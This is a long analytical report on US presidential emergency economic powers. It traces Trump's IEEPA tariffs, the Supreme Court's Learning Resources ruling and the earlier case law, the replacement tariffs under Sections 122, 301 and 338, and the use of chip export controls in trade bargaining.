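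On 2 April Trump declared an emergency over "large and persistent" trade deficits. This time he taxed imports from all trading partners at a minimum of 10 per cent, with higher rates for dozens of countries, even where a trade agreement promised a lower rate. China retaliated, and in little more than a week Trump raised its new rate from 34 per cent to 84 and then to 125. The drug tariff brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. On the day he set the 125 per cent rate, he suspended the higher rates for most other countries for 90 days, leaving their goods taxed at the 10 per cent minimum.

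Trump also ended the duty-free treatment of Chinese packages worth less than $800, and later exempted coffee, tea, fruit, beef and some fertilisers from the deficit tariffs. Americans grow very little coffee, so a tariff on it would hardly revive domestic production. That reasoning does not apply to beef, so concern about grocery prices probably explains the exemptions better.

### The case for calling them emergencies

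Trump's orders described the drug influx as a "public health crisis". Fentanyl was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, and much of the supply came from abroad, so this threat fits IEEPA's wording fairly well. Tariffs are a less suitable response, because a duty on lumber or car parts doesn't directly affect smugglers. It can only work by pressing a foreign government to do more to stop them.

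The trade deficit raises the opposite problem. A tariff acts directly on imports, but the United States has run a trade deficit every year since 1976, and it is hard to see how a "persistent" condition can also be an "unusual and extraordinary" one. The administration argued that the damage builds up. According to the April order, deficits had "led to the hollowing out" of American manufacturing and had "undermined critical supply chains". A slow decline can become dangerous, and IEEPA does not require a threat to be sudden. But this argument would let a president declare an emergency over almost any long-standing economic problem, which is what Congress was trying to prevent in 1977.

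The tariffs on Brazil stretched the idea of an emergency further. On 30 July 2025 Trump added 40 percentage points to the tariff on many Brazilian goods. His order cited Brazilian court orders against American social media companies and the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, a former Brazilian president and Trump ally, which it called political persecution. The United States sold more to Brazil than it bought, so a trade deficit could hardly have justified the tariff.

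### Tariffs as a bargaining tool

The suspended rates gave other governments a reason to negotiate. Trump announced a 20 per cent tariff on the European Union in April 2025 and threatened 30 per cent in July. Later that month the two sides settled on 15 per cent, and the EU agreed to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. Japan and South Korea also settled at 15 per cent and promised large investments in the United States.

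A truce with China caps the tariffs on its goods from Trump's second term at 20 per cent, on top of about 25 per cent from his first. Reuters (2026) reported that the truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues* (2026) put the average duty actually paid on Chinese goods at 34.7 per cent in November 2025, the highest for any major trading partner.

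Presidents have long used IEEPA sanctions to bargain, so bargaining alone is not evidence of drift. The test is whether the concessions relate to the declared threat. Iran had to release the hostages whose capture had caused the emergency. The EU's tariff cuts are reasonably related to a trade deficit, and the promises of border enforcement were reasonably related to drug smuggling. Ending a criminal trial in Brazil would have had no connection to American trade.

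### Paying back $166 billion

By the time of the ruling, importers had paid about $166 billion in IEEPA tariffs. The budget watchdog CRFB estimates in *Section 301 & 338 Tariffs Replace Less Than 60% of Lost IEEPA Revenue* that the tariffs in place in November 2025 would have raised $2.7 trillion by 2036. The ruling removed $1.7 trillion of that, including refunds.

Judge Richard Eaton of the Court of International Trade hears all the refund cases. In March 2026 he ruled that every importer who had paid the tariffs was entitled to a refund, and the next month he ordered the government to pay them all. The administration disputes that order and wants to pay only the importers who sued (Rogelberg 2026, *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*).

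The customs agency built an online claims system and had returned about $100 billion by 31 July, according to ANI's *US Refunds $100B in Voided Trump Tariffs* (2026). The total passed $115 billion in August. Caixin's *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (2026) reports that the refunds used up nearly half of the government's tariff revenue for the 2026 fiscal year.

The remaining money is harder to return. Some small importers ran into technical errors or lacked the right paperwork, and others had used a larger company as their official importer. The agency also postponed the next phase of the refund system while it checked that refunds would not affect other duties, according to Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'*.

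On 8 October the trade court allowed a class action on behalf of all unpaid importers. Their lawyers asked on 10 November for an order that would pay them automatically, and the government has until 9 December to respond. Shoppers who paid higher prices have to rely on companies to pass the money on.

### Three replacement laws

Trump had other statutes available, each with its own limits.

| Law | What has to come first | Highest rate | Time limit | Tariffs before 2026? |
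|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | A serious balance-of-payments problem | 15 per cent | 150 days, unless Congress extends it | None |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | An investigation of unfair foreign trade practices | None | Four years, unless an industry that benefits asks for more | Yes, including those on China from 2018 |
| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | A finding that a country discriminates against American commerce | 50 per cent | None | None |

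Sections 301 and 338 are not emergency powers, since neither requires a crisis. CRFB describes Section 301 tariffs as having no statutory time limit. That is nearly right in practice, because protected industries have a strong incentive to ask for extensions.

### Section 122: 150 days

On the evening of the ruling, Trump withdrew the IEEPA tariffs and ordered a worldwide tariff of 10 per cent under Section 122, which no president had used for half a century. The next day he announced on social media that he was raising the rate to the maximum of 15 per cent. Two days later he had issued no order to do so (Ringel and Crosswy, 2026, *Understanding the New Section 122 Tariffs*), and the rate was still 10 per cent when the tariff ended.

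The Court of International Trade ruled the tariff illegal, but the government appealed, and the appeal was still pending in late July. The tariff's 150 days ran out on 24 July. The statute's time limit therefore gave importers more certain relief than the court ruling did, but a new set of tariffs started the same day.

### Section 301: the same tariffs on new grounds

The US Trade Representative, who runs Section 301 investigations, had announced the plan on the day of the Supreme Court's ruling. *Where Tariff Policy Stands Now*, from the manufacturers' association NAM, quotes the office as intending investigations "to cover most major trading partners". In March the office opened two sets of investigations. The first covered whether 60 economies, counting the EU as one, failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. The second covered whether 16 of those economies had too much factory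 capacity.

On 2 June the office found against all 60 economies on forced labour. The public had until 6 July to comment and hearings began the next day, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026). The tariffs took effect on 24 July at 10 or 12.5 per cent, depending on whether an economy had taken steps against imports made with forced labour.

The finding has some substance, since American companies may not import goods made with forced labour, while competitors in countries without such a ban can buy cheaper materials. But a general tariff on almost every exporter is a blunt response. Peter Harrell, a trade lawyer who served under Biden, called the investigation a "pretext". Rainey (2026), in *Trump Admin Announces New Double-Digit Tariffs on 60 Countries*, also quotes the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who told Congress that the legal authorities "have changed, but the trade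 strategy has not".

Greer announced the results of the capacity investigation on 25 November and proposed tariffs on 14 economies. The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* (2026) lists rates of 20 per cent for China, 18 per cent for Indonesia, Thailand and three of their neighbours, and 15 per cent for the EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan. If both Section 301 tariffs apply to a product, importers would pay only the higher one. The public can still comment, and the tariffs could start in January.

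When Greer's office opened the investigation, it compared the share of factory capacity in use worldwide, about 75 per cent, with a "healthy" rate of about 80 per cent. Menzie Chinn's *What the Heck Is “Structural Excess Capacity”?* (Econbrowser, 2026) traces the 80 per cent figure to studies of the steel industry. By that standard the whole world has excess capacity, so the comparison cannot show which countries are at fault.

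The proposed rates also follow the trade deals. Econbrowser's *Enhancing Affordability, Trump Style* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that no country's overall rate would exceed the level in its agreement. One of Reuters' sources said that China's rate would jump if the truce expired, to give Beijing a reason to extend it. Spare capacity in Chinese factories will not change on 10 January, so a rate that rises on that date must serve another purpose.

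Brazil is also still a target, although the Bolsonaro prosecution no longer appears as the legal ground. In July 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent Section 301 tariff on Brazilian goods over the country's trade practices, and AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026) reports that his administration proposed more in November.

It is less clear how these tariffs will fare in court. Kennedy and Reade (2026), in *Section 301 Tariffs and China*, expected them to face legal hurdles. Section 301, unlike IEEPA, plainly authorises tariffs, so a challenger would have to attack the findings used to justify them.

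### Section 338: a law from 1930

On 20 July 2026 Trump announced tariffs of 50 per cent on Canadian products ranging from hockey sticks to beer, to start on 19 August. He relied on Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, better known as Smoot-Hawley. American negotiators had threatened to use the provision in the 1930s, but no president had imposed a tariff under it. Ryan Majerus, a former trade official, told the Associated Press that it was "completely untested".

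Trump accused Canada of discriminating against American cars, alcohol and cheese. *What to know about the 50% tariffs Trump is imposing on Canada* (Wiseman and Anderson, 2026) explains that he was angry that Canada had retaliated against his 2025 tariffs. Most Canadian provinces, for example, had banned the sale of American alcohol. Canada was retaliating partly against the drug tariff, which the Supreme Court had since found unlawful. Whatever provoked them, the alcohol bans are still discrimination in the ordinary sense, and that is a more specific basis for a tariff than the forced labour findings.

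The tariffs covered only about $20 billion of the $389 billion in imports that Americans bought from Canada in 2025, but they applied to USMCA-compliant goods, which Trump had often exempted before. On 8 September he banned some Canadian imports and removed products such as cement from the tariff list, according to McClelland and Wong (2026), in *TPC Tariff Tracker*.

Majerus thought the legal case for Section 338 tariffs was weaker than the case for the IEEPA tariffs. The US International Trade Commission, an independent agency, may have to investigate first, and newer laws such as Section 301 may have made Section 338 obsolete. But Congress never repealed Section 338, so neither objection is sure to succeed.

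### How much the ruling changed

정 (2026) reports, in *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망*, the Yale Budget Lab's estimates of the average tariff on all US imports throughout the episode.

| Date | Average tariff |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.5 per cent |
| April 2025, at its peak | Nearly 23 per cent |
| Just before the ruling in February 2026 | 13.8 per cent |
| Late November 2026 | 11.2 per cent |
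| If the November proposals take effect | 13.9 per cent |

On these figures, the average tariff had by late November fallen by less than a quarter of its increase since January 2025, and the new tariffs would reverse the whole fall. The ruling did not cause all of the fall, because Trump also reduced some metal tariffs in 2026.

Other estimates of the current level range from about 7 per cent, in *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV* (Krugman, 2026), to 12 per cent, from the Tax Foundation. They differ partly because importers switch to goods and suppliers with lower tariffs, and partly because of exemptions. Krugman singles out the exemption for chips that AI companies import from Asia. Smith (2026), in *The gap between statutory and actual tariff rates*, reports that the government collected less than half of the announced rates in 2025. The Tax Foundation uses a different method from Yale but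 found much the same pattern. It put the average above 14 per cent before the ruling and said it would probably return to about that level, according to Rainey (2026), in *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*.

Revenue has recovered less fully. CRFB expects the replacements, including the November proposals, to make up about 80 per cent of the revenue lost because of the ruling.

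The average also does not show the change in how quickly a president can act. Under IEEPA, Trump more than tripled a tariff on China in about a week. Under Section 301, his officials needed four months to impose the first tariffs and eight months to propose the second, and they had to publish findings and hear objections. The objections may have had some effect, since the final version of the forced labour tariffs had more exemptions and lower rates for some countries. CRFB lowered its revenue estimate from $980 billion to $900 billion because of those changes.

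Voters have had less influence so far. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in the November elections, and exit polls showed that voters were deeply dissatisfied with tariffs, but he announced the new tariffs three weeks later. A bill to repeal them would face his veto.

Section 338 could restore much of the lost speed. If the courts uphold the Canadian tariffs and require no investigation, a president could impose tariffs of up to 50 per cent on imports from any country he accuses of discrimination, for as long as he likes and without declaring an emergency.

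## How courts have reviewed emergency economic powers, from Yoshida to Learning Resources

In April 1952, with a strike about to interrupt arms production for the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized this, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Later judges have relied heavily on a concurring opinion in that case by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an act, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. Jackson also refused to recognise an unwritten emergency power, and suggested that emergency powers may "tend to kindle emergencies". He had prosecuted Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, and he pointed to Germany's Weimar constitution, which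 let the president suspend basic rights in a crisis. Governments did so more than 250 times in 13 years.

His scheme gave presidents a reason to look for a statute, because a broadly worded one could move them from the weakest legal position to the strongest. Most later cases have therefore been about what the wording of a standing emergency power allows.

### Yoshida and the limits of Nixon's surcharge

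Richard Nixon's 1971 import surcharge lasted four months, and the lawsuit over it took about four years. Yoshida International, which imported zippers from Japan, sued for a refund. In 1974 the Customs Court ruled for the company, holding that the power to "regulate" imports under TWEA did not let a president set new duties as he saw fit. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals reversed in 1975. It agreed that a president has no tariff power of his own, but found that Congress had delegated enough of its power to cover this surcharge.

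The appeals judges stressed how limited the surcharge was. Nixon had called it temporary, it applied only to goods that had already received US tariff concessions, and it never raised a duty above the rates Congress had authorised. The Congressional Research Service's *Court Decisions Regarding Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2025) adds that the judges refused to approve other tariffs in advance. They said any future surcharge imposed to address the balance of payments would have to stay within the limits of Section 122.

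They also said they would review what a president did in response to an emergency, but not normally whether the emergency existed or should continue, because they considered that a political question. Courts still behave this way.

### Two decades of deference

The Supreme Court first interpreted IEEPA in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Dames & Moore, an engineering company, was suing Iran for unpaid bills when the United States and Iran agreed on terms for freeing the hostages. To carry out the agreement, Ronald Reagan suspended Americans' claims against Iran in US courts so that an international tribunal could decide them. The Court held that IEEPA let a president cancel court orders tying up Iranian property and send the property back to Iran, but it found nothing in IEEPA that let him suspend the claims.

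The Court upheld the suspension anyway. It relied on the "general tenor" of related laws and on Congress's long acceptance of presidents settling claims with foreign governments. The justices repeatedly said that their decision was narrow, but they counted Congress's inaction in the president's favour. Doing so was more reasonable in 1981 than after *Chadha*, which two years later ended Congress's power to terminate an emergency by simple majorities.

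*Regan v. Wald* (1984) concerned the TWEA embargo on Cuba, which Congress had preserved through its 1977 grandfather clause. On the clause's cut-off date, 1 July 1977, a general licence allowed Americans to pay for travel to Cuba. In 1982 the Treasury withdrew the licence for most tourists and business travellers, and some would-be travellers sued.

The Court ruled for the government by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the ban on dealings with Cuba had been in force all along and the licence was only an exception to it. The dissenters thought Congress meant to preserve existing restrictions, not to permit new ones. Their reading better fits Congress's reason for the clause, which was to avoid a fight over controls already in place. Under the majority's reading, a president could tighten an old embargo without declaring an emergency under the stricter 1977 rules.

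Lower courts were just as reluctant to question an emergency itself. In 1982 an appeals court upheld the conviction of a California company that had sold laser mirrors to the Soviet Union in 1976. The ordinary export law had lapsed at the time of the sale, and Gerald Ford was relying on TWEA instead. The company argued that there was no genuine emergency, but the judges cited *Yoshida* and declined to consider the question. In 1986 a federal judge in Massachusetts gave a similar answer to a company that challenged the Nicaragua embargo. An appeals court also rejected that company's argument that the emergency had ended because Congress had never held its six-monthly meeting to consider a vote.

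### Crisis powers and the major questions doctrine

Courts were much less deferential in two cases arising from the COVID-19 pandemic. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, barred landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent. It relied on a 1944 law that allows regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease and gives examples such as fumigation and the destruction of infected animals.

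The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The majority read the examples as describing measures that act directly on a disease. Evictions can spread infection if they make people move in with others, but that reasoning would also have let the agency order free grocery deliveries or free internet service to keep people at home.

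*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a law that lets the education secretary "waive or modify" student loan rules in a national emergency. Joe Biden's administration tried to use it to cancel about $430 billion of debt. Its lawyers argued that courts should read an emergency statute broadly because its purpose was to let officials respond to unforeseen events. The Court disagreed, holding that a power to modify rules did not include replacing them with a new programme of that size.

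Both decisions fall under the major questions doctrine, as the Court has called it since 2022. When the executive claims a power of vast economic or political significance, it must show that Congress clearly authorised that power. Judges are especially suspicious when officials claim a large power under an old law that nobody had used that way before.

The doctrine does not block every large emergency measure. In 2022 the Court let Biden require vaccination for millions of health workers under a general power to set safety conditions for hospitals that receive federal money. Federal officials had long set infection rules for those hospitals, and vaccine requirements were already common in health care, though usually imposed by states.

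Because novelty counts against the government, the doctrine works better against sudden drift than gradual drift. A president who extends a power a little at a time can cite each step as precedent for the next. IEEPA sanctions expanded this way, while the IEEPA tariffs had no precedent under that law.

### The tariff cases before they reached the Supreme Court

Small businesses and a group of states began suing over Donald Trump's IEEPA tariffs in April 2025, and the Court of International Trade ruled for them the following month. IEEPA lets a president use its powers only to "deal with" the declared threat. One reason for the ruling was that the tariffs imposed over drug trafficking did not do this, because they only put pressure on foreign governments. No higher court adopted that reasoning.

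The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit affirmed the result in August by seven votes to four, on narrower grounds. It held that IEEPA did not authorise tariffs without limits on time, scope and amount. Four judges in the majority would have ruled out all IEEPA tariffs, while the other three left open whether a president could impose limited ones like Nixon's. The government kept collecting the tariffs during the appeals because both courts' orders were on hold.

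The Supreme Court heard the case together with one that Learning Resources, a maker of educational toys, had filed in an ordinary federal court in Washington. The decision is named after the company, but the justices ordered its suit dismissed because only the trade court could hear it. The ruling against the tariffs came in the suit led by V.O.S. Selections, a wine importer.

### What six justices agreed on

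Seven justices wrote opinions in *Learning Resources*. Only parts of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion had a majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Neil Gorsuch, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined those parts.

The majority began with the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. A tariff is a tax on imports, and the government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose one in peacetime. The case therefore depended on whether two words in IEEPA, "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart, authorized the president to impose tariffs.

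The Court gave several reasons why those words do not cover tariffs:

- IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, such as "block" and "prohibit", but mentions neither tariffs nor duties.
- Congress has let many officials "regulate" things, yet the government could not name one law where that word included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates share trading but cannot tax it.
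- The same sentence of IEEPA covers exports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. If "regulate" included taxing, part of the law would be unconstitutional.
- No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly fifty years, although presidents had used it often for other purposes.

The government replied that Congress must have approved tariffs when it copied TWEA's wording into IEEPA two years after *Yoshida*. The majority answered that one cautious decision from a specialised appeals court had not settled what the words meant. It added that the House committee, in the report that mentioned *Yoshida*, had complained that presidents were turning TWEA into something Congress never intended.

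### The three-justice opinion on major questions

Roberts would also have decided the case under the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part. He argued that the doctrine applies especially strongly when a president claims Congress's power over taxes. Other tariff laws use words like "duty", and most limit the rate, the duration or the procedure. The stakes were high, since the government itself had told the Court that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and support trade agreements worth up to $15 trillion.

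Roberts rejected an exception for emergency laws, quoting Jackson's warning from 1952 and noting that the Iran emergency was still in force. He was also concerned that a mistake would be hard to undo, because on the government's reading a president could impose the tariffs with a declaration no court could review, and Congress could stop them only with enough votes to override a veto.

Gorsuch developed this last point in a concurring opinion. A private employer can withdraw authority from an agent who goes too far, but Congress would have to overcome a veto to do the same, so a court that reads a statute generously may permanently give away one of Congress's powers. Gorsuch traced the requirement of clear authority to English cases, including one from 1786 in which judges stopped a company of knife makers from seizing badly made forks.

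Barrett agreed with the result but objected to treating the doctrine as a way to restrain ambitious officials. She sees it as part of reading a statute in the ordinary way, because a sensible reader expects Congress to make the largest decisions itself. She argued that a judge who rejects the most natural meaning of a law to protect Congress is making policy.

### Kagan and Jackson: the same result without the doctrine

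Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the government lost under the normal rules for reading a statute. She counted 99 possible actions in the key sentence of IEEPA, which applies nine verbs to 11 kinds of transaction, such as "importation" and "transfer". Apart from regulating importation, the power the government relied on, none of these actions raises revenue. Import quotas and quarantines fit with the rest because they restrict trade, but she thought a tariff would be "the odd man out".

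Gorsuch accused Kagan of inconsistency because she had read broad laws generously in the eviction and student debt cases. The criticism has some force, because "waive or modify" in the student debt law is hardly broader than "regulate" in IEEPA. But the tariff case differed in that Congress had written separate tariff laws with their own limits, which a president who could impose any tariff under IEEPA would not need to follow.

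Jackson wrote separately about what Congress had said it was doing, relying on four committee reports: two from 1941, when Congress added "regulate" and "importation" to TWEA, and two from 1977. All four described a power to freeze or control foreign property. This is good evidence of the law's main purpose but weaker evidence that it excludes tariffs, because a short summary of a law may not mention every use.

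### The dissents

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that tariffs have always been an ordinary way to regulate imports. Nixon had announced his surcharge on national television, and a court had upheld it under the same words Congress later used in IEEPA. In 1976 the Supreme Court had also allowed fees on imported oil under Section 232, which lets a president "adjust" imports. Kavanaugh reasoned that members of Congress who wanted to exclude tariffs from IEEPA in 1977 would have changed the wording.

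This argument has some historical support. At least some members of Congress knew of the problem, because Lowenfeld had urged the House committee to change the language. But the records do not show whether Congress kept the wording because it approved of *Yoshida* or only because it did not want to reopen the question.

Kavanaugh also thought it odd that, under the majority's reading, a president could ban every import from China but could not charge a $1 tariff on any of them. The majority replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue. In practice, a president has reason to use bans sparingly, because they deprive American buyers of products and bring the government no money, whereas a tariff gives the government money that Congress never voted to raise.

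Kavanaugh argued that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, where Congress often gives presidents broad powers on purpose. He cited *Dames & Moore*, in which the Court had upheld Reagan's action without any clear authorisation. Roberts answered that tariffs are different because the Constitution gives presidents no share of that power in peacetime. Kavanaugh added that either house of Congress could still check the president by refusing to fund the tariffs' administration. Trump found other money for the border wall, which suggests that this check is less reliable than it sounds.

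Thomas also wrote alone, arguing that Congress may delegate almost all of its power to tax imports. In his view, the Constitution bars Congress from delegating its power only when the resulting rules would take away life, liberty or property, and import taxes don't do that because importing goods is a privilege.

### How strong the doctrine is now

In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Ronald Levin argues that *Learning Resources* weakened the doctrine. Roberts never said he would have ruled differently without it, and Barrett now describes it as ordinary interpretation.

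That seems right for foreign affairs. Kagan's group does not accept the doctrine, and Kavanaugh's group would not use it there, which leaves at most three votes. But Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito still support it in domestic cases. With Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, that makes six potential supporters in an emergency at home, such as a pandemic, even if they disagree about why the doctrine exists. A president therefore has an incentive to present a domestic measure as a response to a foreign threat.

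### What the justices left undecided

The businesses argued that long-standing trade deficits were not an "unusual and extraordinary" threat. Kavanaugh dismissed this argument in a footnote, and the majority did not address it. The majority also did not decide whether the government is right that courts cannot review an emergency declaration at all.

The majority also declined to define the full scope of the power to regulate imports. It gave no reason to doubt the legality of ordinary sanctions, and cited a ban on diamonds from Sierra Leone as an example of how presidents had used the Act. Import bans and quotas therefore look safe, although Kavanaugh warned that Roberts's reasoning on major questions could threaten quotas, which can do as much economic damage as tariffs.

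It is less clear whether IEEPA allows licence fees. The statute expressly lets a president act through licences, and Kavanaugh pointed out that a fee for an import licence can have the same effect as a tariff. The majority emphasised revenue, which suggests that a large fee would fail, but it did not say so.

The decision left Section 232 as it was, because that law gives presidents broader discretion and mentions duties. When Kavanaugh listed other laws that might support the same tariffs, the majority refused to speculate about them.

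### How well courts check drift

The table counts the time from the government's first use of a disputed measure to the last ruling on whether it was lawful.

| Case | First use | Final ruling | Time taken | Did the government win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Youngstown* | April 1952 | June 1952 | 8 weeks | No |
| *Yoshida* | August 1971 | 1975 | About 4 years | Yes |
| *Dames & Moore* | February 1981 | July 1981 | 4 months | Yes |
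| *Regan v. Wald* | April 1982 | June 1984 | Just over 2 years | Yes |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* | September 2020 | August 2021 | Just under 1 year | No |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* | August 2022, when Biden announced the plan | June 2023 | 10 months | No |
| *Learning Resources* | February 2025 | February 2026 | Just over 1 year | No |

When the government lost, it lost within about a year. How much effect the measure had in that year depended on whether judges blocked it while the case continued. Lower courts blocked Biden's plan before it cancelled any debt, but importers kept paying the IEEPA tariffs until the Supreme Court ruled. The table leaves out cases that never reached a final ruling, such as the border wall suits, during which the government kept building for most of two years.

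In all four defeats, judges ruled on whether the president or an agency had the power to seize mills, ban evictions, cancel debt or charge tariffs. None of them held that the crisis was not real. The courts that heard direct challenges to an emergency in the 1980s refused to decide them, and did not treat an emergency's age as a reason to end it. A court is therefore unlikely to stop a president who uses a power that the law plainly provides, such as freezing property, even if the emergency is doubtful or decades old.

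Judges have good reasons to be cautious about reviewing whether an emergency exists. They lack the president's intelligence reports, and wrongly ending an emergency could do serious harm. Asking whether a measure deals with the declared threat, as the trade court did, avoids some of this difficulty because a judge need not decide how serious the threat is. But that test could also invalidate many ordinary sanctions, since freezing a government's assets usually works by putting pressure on it rather than by addressing the threat directly. A court that adopted the test would have to explain why the president may apply pressure by freezing assets but not by imposing tariffs.

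The count is also much longer if it starts with the legal theory instead of Trump's tariffs. Nixon's lawyers were defending a tariff as a way to "regulate" imports in the early 1970s, and the Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2026. For most of that time, no president relied on it to impose a tariff, so nobody had one to challenge.

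## Chip export controls and entity listings in trade bargaining and as a source of revenue

Judges have had much less influence over export controls than over tariffs, partly because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual judicial review of agencies. The Act gave a permanent legal basis to rules that presidents had kept in force by declaring a series of emergencies, so a president no longer has to declare an emergency to restrict exports. Donald Trump linked controls on two Chinese companies to trade talks in his first term, and in his second he also asked for a share of the revenue from the exports he allowed.

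### How the 2018 Act works

The Act's statement of policy, published on the US government's govinfo site, allows export controls "only to the extent necessary" to restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security, to "further significantly" US foreign policy, or to meet international obligations. Its more specific aims include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction and protecting human rights.

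These purposes do not include raising money. Trade bargaining is harder to exclude, because negotiating with China is part of foreign policy. Officials have also always considered commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes how Congress and presidents have tried for decades to balance security against the competitiveness of American exporters.

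The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods, often defined by technical thresholds. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product, the destination and the user. The bureau reviews applications under a policy such as case-by-case review or a "presumption of denial", which in practice is close to a ban. It can therefore open a closed market by changing the review policy, even if the product stays on the list. Congress wanted applications decided within about 30 days, according to the licensing provisions on govinfo.

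The Entity List restricts exports to named buyers. A committee of officials from several departments can add a foreign company by majority vote if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company almost anything the export rules cover, including ordinary products that need no licence for other customers. The committee must vote unanimously to remove a company. The department created the list in 1997 for buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction and later widened the grounds for listing. Congress accepted the wider grounds in the 2018 Act.

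### The security case for the chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration required licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It argued that China could use these chips to design weapons, plan military operations and monitor its own citizens. The controls covered the whole country because Chinese companies share technology with the armed forces, and American officials could not reliably tell harmless buyers from dangerous ones.

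Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. Much of the later argument depends on which of these aims is right. Selling China an older chip may do little harm if a modest lead is enough, but if the lead should be as large as possible, selling any chip better than China can make itself reduces it.

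Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, designed slower versions of its chips that fell just below the 2022 thresholds. After the bureau tightened the thresholds in October 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes several rounds of tightening after 2022.

### ZTE and Huawei

In 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, admitted illegally sending American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The Commerce Department later found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and in April 2018 it banned the company from receiving American exports for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within a month it had stopped its main operations.

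On 13 May Trump wrote that he and Xi Jinping, China's president, were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because too many Chinese jobs had been lost. The next day he linked the case to the trade deal he was negotiating. Under a settlement in June, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow. It also replaced its board and agreed to have a compliance team, chosen by the Commerce Department, in place for ten years. The ban ended in July.

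The Senate had voted to restore the ban in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators from the two houses removed that provision. The final bill included the Export Control Reform Act, which gave presidents permanent authority to control exports weeks after one had used an export control in trade talks.

The terms of the settlement did address ZTE's offence. ZTE had lied about its compliance, so it got new managers and outside monitors, and the money it paid was a penalty for breaking the law. The main evidence that trade also influenced the decision is Trump's own explanation.

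In May 2019, a few days after the trade talks had broken down, the Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company, and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, citing criminal charges that Huawei had evaded sanctions on Iran. A week later Trump called Huawei very dangerous but said it might be part of a trade deal. After meeting Xi in June, he said American companies could sell to it again, and some received licences.

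But the trade agreement of January 2020 left Huawei out, and that May the department extended the restrictions to chips made abroad with American equipment. Trump's willingness to bargain did not stop the restrictions from tightening, but it made it harder to tell whether he regarded Huawei as a danger or as something to trade.

### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it had made or ordered and could no longer sell there. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) calls the requirement an important bargaining chip in the US-China tariff contest. In July the government promised to grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of an agreement over Chinese rare earth magnets.

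The next month Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. International Business Times' *Nvidia, AMD To Hand Over 15% Of China AI Chip Revenue* describes the payment as a condition of the licences. But an official at the Bureau of Industry and Security told Export Compliance Daily that the licences themselves did not explicitly state this condition (*US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025).

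The US government's 15 per cent share of sales would have raised very little money, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the US share would have been about $7.5 million. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, which would have added about $59 million. Both amounts are calculated from the agreed rate and are not confirmed payments.

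### The H200 and the tariff that collects 25 per cent

Trump met Xi in October 2025. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second-best AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent. He called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

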